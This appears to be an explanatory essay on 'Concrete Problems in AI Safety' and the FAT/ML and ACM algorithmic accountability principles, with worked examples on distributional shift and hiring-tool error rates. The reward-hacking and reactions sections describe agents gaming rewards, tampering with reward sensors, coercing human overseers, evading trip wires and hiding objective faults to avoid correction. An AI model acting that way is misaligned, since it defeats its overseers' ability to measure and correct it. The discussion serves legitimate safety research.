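In *reward hacking*, the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call the second case Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

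Real systems had already done such things. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit that could keep time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They also describe an advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which makes those adverts look even more popular, so a brief burst of interest leads to permanent dominance.

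"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that these mistakes have general causes that research could address, and are not just individual designers' poor choices of objectives. One cause is that a robot can see only part of the office, so any reward based on what it sees will be imperfect. Another is that the reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a chip, and a capable agent could tamper with it. The paper treats this as especially worrying if a human provides the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

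"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten possible defences against reward hacking and doesn't claim that any is sufficient. Capping the reward would prevent some extreme strategies, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still close its eyes. Designers could also deliberately leave a weakness in the system as a *trip wire*, and shut the agent down if it exploits the weakness. According to the paper, a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat in some less obvious way.

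Scalable oversight is the problem of what to do when good feedback is rare. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones. It could ask about every object, but Amodei told Baum that nobody would sell such a robot, since the owner might as well do the cleaning. Judging some objects takes quite a lot of knowledge. A concert ticket, for example, becomes rubbish once the concert is over.

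The main proposal is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of cases, but researchers judge it on all of them, so it has to learn which easily checked signals predict the reward. It might learn first that asking "is the room clean?" is nearly as good as a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is often good enough. Occasional real inspections should discourage cheating, because an agent that hides dirt under the rug makes visible dirt useless for predicting its reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest a first experiment in which an agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes of a simple control task, to test whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw its reward in every episode.

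*Safe exploration* concerns harm during learning, when an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Researchers had studied this problem more than the other four, partly because robot helicopters can crash while learning. Engineers could program a helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when they know all the dangers in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. Other methods include practising in simulation and letting the agent experiment only where someone can still rescue it, such as high above the ground. The agent could also ask a person before doing anything risky, but it might need to ask too often, which brings back the problem of oversight.

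### Distributional shift and importance weighting

A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. Some of the authors had seen this in systems they trained themselves. Amodei and colleagues want a system in new conditions to perform well most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses p_0(x) for the probability of an input x in training and p\*(x) for its probability in use. Suppose 90% of the training recordings are clean and 10% are noisy, but customers' recordings are half clean and half noisy. The system makes errors on 5% of clean recordings and 40% of noisy ones.

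> Error in training: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%
>
> Error in use: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

The system receives the difficult kind of recording more often than before, though it is no worse at handling either kind. A developer who looked only at the average training error would expect far fewer mistakes.

Developers usually have plenty of labelled data from training and little or none from use. In this case, they might know how often customers' recordings are noisy without having correct transcripts of any of them. *Importance weighting* uses that knowledge to weight each training example by p\*(x)/p_0(x), so that examples more common in use than in training count for more.

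Here a clean recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a noisy one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 1,000 training recordings, the system gets 45 of the 900 clean ones wrong and 40 of the 100 noisy ones. After weighting, the clean errors count as 25 and the noisy errors as 200. The total is 225 in 1,000, or 22.5%, which is the system's error rate in use. The developer can also retrain the system with these weights, so that mistakes on noisy speech count more.

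The method becomes unreliable when the training data is very different from the data the system handles in use. Suppose only 1 of the 1,000 training recordings is noisy. Its weight is then 500, so it accounts for half of the estimate. The estimated error is about 2.5% if the system gets that recording right and about 52.5% if it gets it wrong, while the true figure is 22.5%. If none of the training recordings were noisy, there would be none to reweight.

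Importance weighting also assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that inputs may become more or less common but the correct output y for each input x stays the same, or p_0(y|x) = p\*(y|x). Speech can violate this assumption, because a sound that means "pen" in one accent may mean "pin" in another. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and untestable. Testing it would require correct outputs that the developer doesn't have, so a system could fail without anyone noticing.

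"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews several alternatives, including methods that try to predict a system's error rate from unlabelled data. It also suggests training on many kinds of data, which had worked for one of its authors in speech recognition. A system that detects unfamiliar input could ask a person for help or gather more information, for instance by moving closer to the speaker.

Amodei also gave Baum the example of Google's photo service, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas about a year earlier. He blamed both the classifier and its training photographs, which he said were of white people, and thought the system should have detected that the images were unfamiliar. So he regarded at least one racially offensive error as an accident of the kind his paper describes. If the training set contained no one with darker skin, importance weighting could not have helped,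 and someone would have had to collect more photographs.

### Fairness and the other related problems

Having set fairness and several other subjects aside in their introduction, Amodei and colleagues return to them near the end and list six related topics, each with a question:

- *Privacy*: how can we protect it when we apply machine learning to sensitive data, such as medical records?
- *Fairness*: how can we make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate?
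- *Security*: what can a malicious adversary do to such a system?
- *Abuse*: how do we prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others?
- *Transparency*: how can people make sense of the workings of a complicated system?
- *Policy*: how will machine learning affect society and the economy, and what should we do about it?

Russell and his co-authors had left out discriminatory decisions without comment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", however, cites six works on fairness in this list, including one on discrimination by hiring algorithms, so its authors knew the research existed. They write that such research has "both urgency and great promise", and that many of the listed topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them.

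"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't explain exactly where accidents end and other topics, such as abuse and security, begin. Abuse falls outside the definition because the user intends the harm. The other boundaries are less clear, and the paper's own examples cross some of them. One example is a language model that produces offensive text without recognising it as offensive. The section on reward hacking also borrows a technique from computer security, isolating the agent from its reward signal.

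Amodei described the boundary to Baum as a division of labour. He and some of his colleagues were very interested in fairness or in the economic effects of machine learning. He had never met anyone who thought that nobody should work on these things, or that only one of them mattered. He said that research requires specialisation, and that he would not object if a large part of the field left social impact to others, as long as enough people worked on it. He thought that too few people had been working on it a year earlier.

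Dividing a research field this way is reasonable, but it works best when the parts are separable. If fairness overlaps with accidents, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says, then people who work on accidents will keep encountering fairness problems, as Amodei did with the photographs. Baum's worry was more practical. Fellow engineers had replied, more or less, "Okay, that's nice. Now get back to work" when he raised social questions with them.

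### Why the authors avoided superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues also set the paper apart from Bostrom's scenarios, which they considered unnecessary and too speculative for their purpose. They say that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied some of the same problems but had not paid much attention to modern machine learning. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

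"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also aimed to recruit other researchers. According to OpenAI, many people in machine learning had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. The paper's agenda of experiments on simple games and speech recordings showed fairly convincingly that some was.

In Conn's transcript, Amodei said his own main reason was the value of feedback from experiments. A researcher can suspect a problem, test for it, find that only part of it occurs, and try again. Amodei found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking and was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, which he agreed might eventually arise. He called his disagreement with the two writers "tactical".

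He also thought the subject was largely the same. If an AI system more powerful than people had the faults described in *Concrete Problems*, he told Baum, the result would be something like the scenarios Bostrom describes. *Concrete Problems* therefore leaves fairness to other people but studies the problems behind superintelligence scenarios in weaker systems. Olah called the five problems "minor issues today" that would become important in future systems.

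### Reactions and objections

Journalists mostly liked the contrast with the Terminator alarm that followed the open letter. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers to put away their plans for underground bunkers. Splinter's *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there* welcomed a "refreshing break" from far-fetched fears. Both missed the connection Amodei saw between the cleaning robot and Bostrom's machines.

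Much of the early praise came from people with links to the paper. Krakovna (2016), writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds such research, highly recommended it. Both had commented on the paper before its release, and Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. The approval of Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and vocal sceptic about long-term risk, is better evidence that the paper appealed to people outside this group. Amodei told Baum that a news article had quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

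People who worked on long-term risk also welcomed the paper, but some disagreed about where to start. MIRI called the agenda "very promising" in its newsletter. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) contrasted two ways of choosing which problems to work on first. Amodei's group had started with the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, because those were easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI's older agenda started with the problems people understood least, because those seemed likely to need the most work.

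Taylor and colleagues, whose new agenda for MIRI fell somewhere between the two, gave a reason to doubt that tests on weak systems are enough. They wanted solutions that would still work for far more capable systems, and considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the system never discovering some fact or strategy. A simple agent may play a video game as its designer hoped, while a more capable one may find a glitch and exploit it for points. A more advanced system might hide a fault in its objective to keep its designers from correcting it. Amodei and his co-authors had already pointed out that the trip wire has this weakness.

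In November, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the danger comes from deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with effects that may be unpredictable and irreversible. They were not writing about *Concrete Problems*, but their argument applies to Amodei's method, because nobody can learn from an experiment whose failure is irreversible. Amodei's answer, in effect, was that researchers would learn enough from earlier and smaller failures. That depends on weak systems having the same faults as strong ones. Some faults clearly did appear in weak systems, since learning agents were already exploiting glitches in video games, but nobody could show in 2016 that all of them would.

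On 25 June 2016, four days after *Concrete Problems* came out, the New York Times (2016) published Kate Crawford's opinion article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism, racism and other discrimination that people were already building into machine learning systems. She was criticising Musk and Bostrom, and her criticism largely doesn't apply to *Concrete Problems*, which also tried to move the discussion towards existing technology. But the paper moved it to robots and speech recognisers, and gave discrimination one line in a list.

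Baum (2016) replied to Crawford in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October, arguing that the same work could serve both sides. His example was research on avoiding side effects, which might stop a military drone from killing civilians and later stop a superintelligent stock trader from attacking people. Neither case involves discrimination, so the reply does not really address Crawford's complaint. Research on side effects in Baum's sense could make a great deal of progress without helping anyone rejected by a hiring program.

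Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at AI Now, later criticized the definition more directly. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compares three of the five problems with real failures. In one, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe point out that the cars were effectively being tested in public, so people should have expected them to fail.

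Human oversight existed in this case, but it failed because of how the company ran its tests. A definition of an accident based on the design of machine learning systems does not cover that failure. The software's failure also mattered, and *Concrete Problems* has useful terms for it, since a pedestrian in an unexpected place looks a lot like distributional shift.

Raji and Dobbe also discuss a cancer adviser that IBM built for a Texas hospital. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the designers from using patient records, so they trained the system on guidelines and journal articles instead. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients. The case fits the account of scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems" quite well, because the designers used a more accessible substitute for information they could not get.

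Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example is harder to fit to the definition. Netflix released customers' records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. Raji and Dobbe use the case to argue that a company may knowingly accept harm to people with less power, so safety research cannot assume a "benevolent designer". If Netflix foresaw the harm to privacy and went ahead, the harm was not an accident as "Concrete Problems" defines one, and better objective functions would not have prevented it.

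*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the criticism to technical safety work in general. It rejects the assumption that safety problems can be solved permanently, and compares AI with earlier disasters in complex systems. Its recommendations include senior jobs for safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for habitual critics within a company.

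## The FAT/ML "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" (2016)

Less than a month after *Concrete Problems* came out, a group of mostly computer scientists began drafting a very different list, meant to tell people who build automated decision systems what they owe to the people affected. They drafted it at a seminar called "Data, Responsibly", held from 17 to 22 July 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar was separate from FAT/ML, which published the list on its website.

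### The seminar and the draft

The seminar's four organisers wrote in *Dagstuhl Reports, Volume 6, Issue 7* (Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, 2016) that algorithms already influenced criminal sentences, college admissions, jobs and credit. They cited Crawford's article from the previous month and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software used in sentencing. Most of the 39 participants were computer scientists, many of them specialists in managing large data collections, and the organisers hoped that this community in particular would take up the subject.

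All thirteen people who wrote the principles attended. Diakopoulos studied how journalists can investigate algorithms, and Friedler worked on ways to audit a model without seeing inside it. Barocas spoke about employment discrimination law. Christo Wilson had traced how advertising companies share data about web users, and Cong Yu of Google worked on automated fact-checking.

Diakopoulos and Friedler wrote up the working group's draft for the seminar report. It has seven principles, the five in the final version plus two on privacy and human experimentation. The final version keeps the wording of those five and renames only one, from "error and uncertainty" to "accuracy". The draft does not include the Social Impact Statement, so the authors probably wrote that later.

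They had settled on five principles by 17 November 2016, when *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* (Diakopoulos and Friedler, 2016) presented them in *MIT Technology Review*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), dates the full document to 24 November.

In the magazine, Diakopoulos and Friedler warned that algorithms could amplify discrimination, wrongly deny people services, or "even seduce an electorate into a false sense of security". The last phrase probably refers to forecasts of the US presidential election, held nine days earlier. They thought the public was becoming aware of these risks, but that developers and product managers needed new ways to design systems they could answer for.

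### "The algorithm did it"

The principles follow from the premise that people design algorithms and create the data behind them, so a person is always ultimately responsible for the resulting decisions. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues write that "the algorithm did it" is not an acceptable excuse, including for mistakes that come from machine learning.

Machine learning makes the excuse more tempting, because nobody wrote the rule that caused the harm. Suppose a hiring model learns to mark down graduates of a particular college. Its developer didn't write that rule, but she chose the training data, decided what the model should predict, and could have tested it before anyone used it.

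The premise does not settle which person is responsible. A hiring tool may involve the engineers who built it, the employer who bought it and the recruiter who relied on it. "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" says the company should appoint someone. According to Diakopoulos and Friedler, this is "not a statement about legal responsibility" but concerns redress, public dialogue and the authority to make changes inside the company. The appointed person must be able to fix a mistake but need not be legally liable for it.

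When a member posted the magazine article to an Italian mailing list, Enrico Nardelli of the University of Rome Tor Vergata objected to its title. He thought people should hold developers accountable, not algorithms, and that treating algorithms like people was a "very slippery slope". His objection applies only to the title, since the premise of the principles is almost exactly his view.

### What the five principles ask for

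*Responsibility* requires a company to give outsiders a visible way to seek redress and to designate someone inside who must deal with problems promptly. Diakopoulos and Friedler suggest this could be as simple as giving someone on the technical team the power and resources to change the system, and publishing that person's contact details.

*Explainability* means that a company can explain its decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms. For example, a defendant who understands how software arrived at a risk score can challenge a mistake in it. Diakopoulos and Friedler reject the idea that neural networks make meaningful explanation impossible, but they do not describe how to produce one. Even simple systems can be difficult to explain. At Dagstuhl, Gerome Miklau and Julia Stoyanovich pointed out that people can know every factor and weight in a college ranking and still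 not understand why one college ranked above another.

The *Accuracy* principle requires developers to identify and record the sources of error in the algorithm and its data, so that people can understand the expected and worst-case results and plan for them. It sets no minimum level of accuracy, so a company whose system is wrong 30% of the time could satisfy it if the company knew that figure and where the errors came from.

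*Auditability* means letting outsiders test the system. The "Principles" call for detailed documentation, terms of use that permit automated audits, and an API, which lets an outside program send in data and receive the system's output. An auditor can then submit two records that differ only in race and compare the results, a test Diakopoulos had earlier proposed for government algorithms. He also argued that publishing source code is usually unnecessary, just as car makers disclose crash-test results without disclosing how they engineered the car. If public audits would expose proprietary information, Diakopoulos and Friedler suggest private ones, as in accounting.

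*Fairness* requires developers to ensure that decisions "do not create discriminatory or unjust impacts" across races, sexes, and other groups. The magazine article goes further and calls on companies to publish the results and criteria of their fairness evaluations.

The word "create" leaves a difficult question open, because a model may add new discrimination or faithfully reproduce inequality already in its data. Another working group at Dagstuhl, which included Barocas and his co-author Michael Hay, discussed whether the person running an algorithm should correct existing inequality. According to Abiteboul and colleagues, the group kept returning to the question and recognised that it was repeating old arguments about affirmative action.

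### The Social Impact Statement

The second half of the document turns the principles into a questionnaire. "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" proposes that developers write a Social Impact Statement and review it at least three times: at the design stage, before launch and after launch. The company should publish the statement at launch so that the public knows what to expect.

The statement must answer 14 guiding questions, such as who is responsible if the product harms users and which groups it may put at a disadvantage. Each principle also comes with first steps, such as checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing the error rate, or making a "sunset plan" for managing risks once the company stops actively developing the product. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), a review of the subject, considers these questions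 more useful for taking concrete action than other lists of principles, and a good starting point for companies.

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks applicants for customer service jobs. It trains the model on the records of past employees, using their managers' ratings as the measure of success. Recruiters will interview the top 300 of every 1,000 applicants. A short version of the statement, as it stands before launch, might look like this:

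| Principle | Entry in the statement |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The head of product can suspend the tool. Rejected applicants can write to a published address and have a recruiter read their application. |
| Explainability | Applicants learn in plain language which factors lowered their score most, and can correct the data about them. |
| Accuracy | Staff checked 200 random records by hand and found mistakes in 14 (7%), mostly wrong employment dates. Changing one date by a month can move an applicant 40 places. |
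| Auditability | Researchers can submit invented applications and see the scores. An outside auditor can inspect the training data, which is too personal to publish. |
| Fairness | The company compared error rates for men and women. |

The 40 places come from a *sensitivity analysis*, a test of how much the output changes when the input is slightly wrong. Someone ranked 320th might have got an interview if not for a typing error, so recruiters shouldn't treat small differences in rank as meaningful.

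To calculate the error rates, the company needs to know which applicants were suitable. It asks experienced recruiters to read 1,000 test applications without seeing the scores, and they judge 300 people suitable. A false negative is a suitable person whom the tool ranks too low for an interview, and a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets one.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
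| Suitable | 180 | 120 |
| Suitable and in the top 300 | 153 | 72 |
| Unsuitable but in the top 300 | 63 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 27 of 180 = 15% | 48 of 120 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 63 of 420 = 15% | 12 of 280 = 4% |
| All errors | 90 of 600 = 15% | 60 of 400 = 15% |

The tool is wrong about 15% of the men and 15% of the women, so a company that compared only overall error rates would find no difference. But it misses 40% of the suitable women and only 15% of the suitable men. If it missed women at the same rate as men, 18 suitable women would lose an interview instead of 48. Cases like this are a good reason for the "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" to ask for the types of error as well as the rates.

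The company might find that the model marks people down for gaps in employment, which more of the women have. It could remove that factor, retrain the model and test it again. The document does not specify how small the difference must be before launch. The relevant step is to calculate the error rates and "assess the potential differential impacts". Measures of fairness can also conflict. The company could therefore complete the statement honestly, publish the 40% figure and launch the tool anyway. This would probably violate the fairness principle, but no step in the procedure would prevent it.

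The review after launch is harder than the one before because the company will see how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. Its ordinary records therefore can't reveal false negatives. To find them, it would have to keep asking recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications. The Principles call for monitoring after launch but don't mention this difficulty. The recruiters may themselves undervalue women, in which case the true false negative rate is higher than 40%.

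### Privacy, experiments and silent omissions

The Dagstuhl draft treated privacy and human experimentation as equal to the other principles, though both were later set aside as "well-covered elsewhere". It told developers to protect users' privacy in any decisions or data inferred from information about them. It also told developers to consider the ethics of experiments in advance, including possible harm to users and how to disclose it. Online companies routinely run such experiments, for instance by showing different users different versions of a page.

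Their reason for dropping both was fair but incomplete. Privacy had its own laws and a large research literature, and co-author Bendert Zevenbergen was already working on ethics guidelines for internet research. But privacy is hard to separate from fairness and auditability. To compare error rates by race or religion, a company must collect or infer the information that privacy rules protect most strictly. The auditability steps also ask it to make sample data available, which for a hiring tool could mean people's job applications. The Principles partly address this by asking whether sensitive information calls for a designated auditor instead of a public audit, but they give no similar advice about the data needed for fairness tests.

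"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" omits catastrophic failure without acknowledging the omission. It comes closest with a question about "realistic worst case scenarios" for how errors might affect society, individuals and stakeholders. A team that writes software for a power grid could reasonably answer "a blackout". For the hiring tool, a realistic worst case might be that many employers buy it and it rejects the same people everywhere. The question is broad enough to cover large disasters, but none of the steps that follow is designed for them.

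The document also doesn't address systems that act on goals of their own. Its main remedy is a person with the authority to change the system, which assumes that the system won't resist being changed. That assumption is reasonable for a program that ranks job applications, but Russell and colleagues had treated how to ensure this in very capable agents as an unsolved problem.

Misuse by attackers is almost absent too. One question is about how a company will allow audits "without opening the system to unwarranted manipulation", which covers applicants who learn how to game a ranking. In his earlier article, Diakopoulos had recommended working out who might exploit each piece of disclosed information, but that advice did not become a principle. Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and marked neither privacy nor "safety, cybersecurity" as a subject of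 the FAT/ML document. The document is short, at 1,359 words by his count, which explains some of the gaps.

### Could it hold anyone to account?

Companies are not required to write a Social Impact Statement. Diakopoulos had himself written in 2015 that he was pragmatic enough "not to expect voluntary compliance with any ethical mandate" where disclosure would damage an organisation's image. He preferred regulations that compel disclosure, or routine audits. A 40% false negative rate for women is the kind of damaging figure he had in mind, and the companies with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them.

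The document could still help companies that want to do better, and regulators could build on its questions. Hagendorff is more pessimistic, arguing that ethics guidelines mostly fail to change what developers do and that companies' own guidelines can persuade legislators that no law is necessary. His point about enforcement applies to this document, but the charge about motives does not fit it well, since eleven of its thirteen authors were academics.

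Addressing the document to developers causes another problem. Developers can test a model and document its data, but the employer who buys the hiring tool decides how many people to interview and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. The document sets out no duties for such buyers. It also gives the people affected a small role before launch, recommending that developers talk to people "familiar with the subtle social context", who may or may not include job applicants.

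"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" describes some of its terms as "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would apply widely, which is understandable in a text that covers both prices and prison sentences. Friedler and co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian had also told the seminar that existing definitions of algorithmic fairness seemed mutually incompatible, so choosing one would have been controversial. But without fixed definitions, two companies can define "unjust" differently, reach opposite conclusions about the same tool and both say they followed the principles.

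None of the 14 questions addresses whether to build the system at all. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) explains that the idea of an impact statement comes from construction. US rules at the time required an environmental impact statement to consider the option of not going ahead. The document never suggests abandoning a project, though a team that thinks seriously about worst cases at the design stage might well do so.

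John Naughton summarised the magazine article in a blog post, *Making algorithms accountable*, and called the principles "Not rocket science, but useful". He liked that they moved from complaint to remedy, "given that algorithms are here to stay". Claudio Agosti, who ran a project that tracked Facebook's algorithm, disputed that premise on the mailing list where Diakopoulos and Friedler's article had appeared. He argued that rules for accountable algorithms end up legitimising the algorithms and strengthening the companies that hold the data. He wanted users to choose and modify the algorithms that sort their information.

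Agosti's alternative would work for a news feed, but job applicants can't choose which algorithm an employer uses on them. They would still need something like the FAT/ML principles, and Agosti accepted that such proposals were welcome for algorithms used in public settings. His objection is strongest for systems that should not exist, because a careful impact statement could make them look respectable.

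The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the document, and the 2022 checklist includes it among examples of algorithmic impact assessment, a practice that some governments later made compulsory. These listings show that people thought the document worth recommending, but not how many companies ever completed a statement.

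## The ACM statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability (2017)

Seven weeks after the FAT/ML principles appeared, ACM's US policy council, USACM, issued a statement. It was meant for both developers and institutions that use algorithms, so it set expectations for employers who buy hiring tools, to whom the FAT/ML principles had assigned no duties.

### A professional society's statement

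ACM had about 100,000 members in 2021, roughly half of them in the United States, according to its *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). USACM represents ACM in dealings with the US government. In June 2016 the council approved a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability, which began work on the statement. Policy statements start in a committee and then need the full council's approval.

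This procedure gave the statement an official standing that the FAT/ML principles lacked, since those appeared only under their authors' own names. A legislator could cite USACM's text as the considered position of a professional body. However, ACM cautioned in its press release that USACM's statements do not necessarily represent the views of the Association.

ACM's European policy committee endorsed the statement that May, and the two bodies jointly reissued it with the same seven principles. According to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), Renee Dopplick, ACM's director of public policy, told members that the joint release would "further expand our policy and media impacts". In August 2021, ACM sent a copy to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing guidance on AI risk, and ACM (2022) recommended the statement to the agencies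 updating the US plan for AI research. These submissions show that ACM thought the statement useful to government, but they don't show that any agency acted on it.

### Why algorithms are opaque

The statement opens by arguing that algorithms help decide who gets education, credit, healthcare and jobs, and that because some of them are opaque, people may be unable to tell when the results are biased or wrong. USACM gives technical, economic and social reasons for the opacity. An algorithm may be hard to explain, transparency may cost too much (for instance by giving away trade secrets), and publishing the input may violate people's expectations of privacy.

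Only the technical reason concerns how an algorithm works. A lender that scores applicants with a ten-line formula could explain it in a minute, but the formula is opaque to applicants if the lender keeps it secret. Such secrecy may have been increasing. At a USACM panel on the statement in Washington in September 2017, Geoff Cohen, who had investigated many companies' algorithms, said that US patent law had weakened while trade secret law had become stronger, and that many companies had responded by hiding their algorithms more carefully. Simson Garfinkel, who moderated the panel and co-chaired USACM's working group, described the discussion in *American Scientist* (2017).

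USACM adds that even well-engineered systems go wrong, because they contain bugs or because the conditions of their use change. Jeanna Matthews, who co-wrote the statement, later gave an example of such a change in *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, describing a system for predicting earthquakes that somebody reused to predict crime. Forecasting an earthquake doesn't affect where it happens, but sending police to a neighbourhood because of a crime forecast affects where they make arrests.

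USACM concludes that policymakers should hold institutions that use algorithms to the same standards as institutions where people make the decisions, whether the software decides alone or only advises a person. This demand is modest because it requires no new idea of what a good decision is. It may be too modest, since a bank can apply a biased model to everyone who asks for a loan, while a biased loan officer affects only the applicants at one branch.

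### The seven principles

The principles take up less than a page:

1. *Awareness*: owners, designers, builders, users and other stakeholders should know about the possible biases in a system and the harm they can do.
2. *Access and redress*: regulators should encourage mechanisms that let people and groups question decisions that harm them and obtain redress.
3. *Accountability*: institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.
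4. *Explanation*: USACM encourages institutions to explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and its specific decisions, particularly in public policy.
5. *Data provenance*: builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and look for biases that the collection may have introduced. Public scrutiny is best for finding mistakes, but privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system can justify limiting access to qualified and authorised people.
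6. *Auditability*: there should be records of models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that auditors can examine them if someone suspects harm.
7. *Validation and testing*: institutions should validate their models rigorously, document the methods and results, and routinely test for discriminatory harm. USACM encourages them to publish the results of these tests.

The wording varies a lot in strength. USACM says institutions "should" test their models, but only encourages them to explain decisions or publish test results. The wording on redress is weaker still, because USACM asks regulators to encourage it rather than asking institutions to provide it.

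Garfinkel wrote that the working group modelled the principles on fair information practices, the rules on handling personal data that privacy regulators had developed over about 40 years. That helps explain why the principles concern procedures such as keeping records and hearing complaints. He also wrote that they respond to public concerns "without placing limits on the possible beneficial uses of algorithms". No principle rules out any use of an algorithm, and neither the USACM statement nor the FAT/ML document discusses whether to build a system at all.

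The statement overlaps heavily with the FAT/ML list but does not cite it. Its only footnote is to a report on big data by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

| FAT/ML principle | Nearest ACM principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountability; access and redress | ACM holds the whole institution responsible and does not ask it to appoint a person or publish a contact |
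| Explainability | Explanation | FAT/ML requires explanations in non-technical terms; ACM encourages explanations |
| Accuracy | Validation and testing | ACM asks for rigorous validation but not for an account of worst cases |
| Auditability | Auditability | FAT/ML wants outsiders to be able to probe a system at any time; ACM wants records ready in case someone suspects harm |
| Fairness | No principle of its own | ACM asks for tests for discriminatory harm, under validation and testing |
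| None | Awareness | New in ACM |
| None | Data provenance | FAT/ML includes it only among the steps of its impact statement |

The ACM statement keeps four of the five FAT/ML principles, mostly in a weaker form, though its call for rigorous validation is arguably stricter than the FAT/ML accuracy principle.

At least one company was voluntarily using the ACM principles as the framework for its transparency report, Dan Rubins told the Washington panel. He was co-founder of that company, Legal Robot, a start-up that analyses contracts and case law. Rubins thought companies could be open without losing their advantage if they knew where it came from. Legal Robot's advantage came partly from how it had collected and labelled its training data. Builders should describe that information under the data provenance principle, so a company like Legal Robot might want the exception for trade secrets.

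### What happened to fairness

The word "fair" does not appear in the 2017 statement. The seventh principle comes closest to addressing fairness, by calling for tests for discriminatory harm. An employer who followed it would discover and document that the hiring tool missed 40% of suitable women and 15% of suitable men, but none of the principles would require the employer to close that gap.

The preamble comes closer to stating an obligation. If an employer that uses software must meet the same standards as one that relies on human recruiters, then the same laws against sex discrimination apply to both. USACM thus relied on existing standards to define unfair treatment, whereas FAT/ML stated its own rule without defining the terms.

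Matthews explains that the statement was meant to make human oversight easier, not to set out "specific ethics for systems". Once people can inspect a system, they can compare it with whatever ethical standard they hold. She adds that cultures rank conflicting ethical values differently. This is a plausible reason for leaving out a fairness principle, especially in a text later shared across two continents. But USACM was not entirely neutral on ethics, since it singled out discrimination as the harm that institutions should routinely test for.

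### When an institution cannot explain its algorithm

In its accountability principle, USACM accepted that some institutions would use algorithms they could not explain in detail, and said these institutions should still be held responsible. The FAT/ML principles had mostly tried to prevent such use by requiring explanations.

Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to decide on loans, and nobody there can explain to an applicant why it rejected her. The bank can't blame the network or the company that sold it. It should have validated the model, tested it for discriminatory harm and kept a record of her application and the result. An auditor could then resubmit her application with a different address. If the network now approves the loan, the auditor has evidence that it penalises her neighbourhood, even though its inner workings remain unexplained.

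An institution can be held responsible for a decision without explaining it, but this depends on someone asking for an audit. The auditability principle applies when someone suspects harm. An applicant who receives no reasons from a bank may have no grounds for suspicion, and the seven principles don't require the bank to tell her that software was involved.

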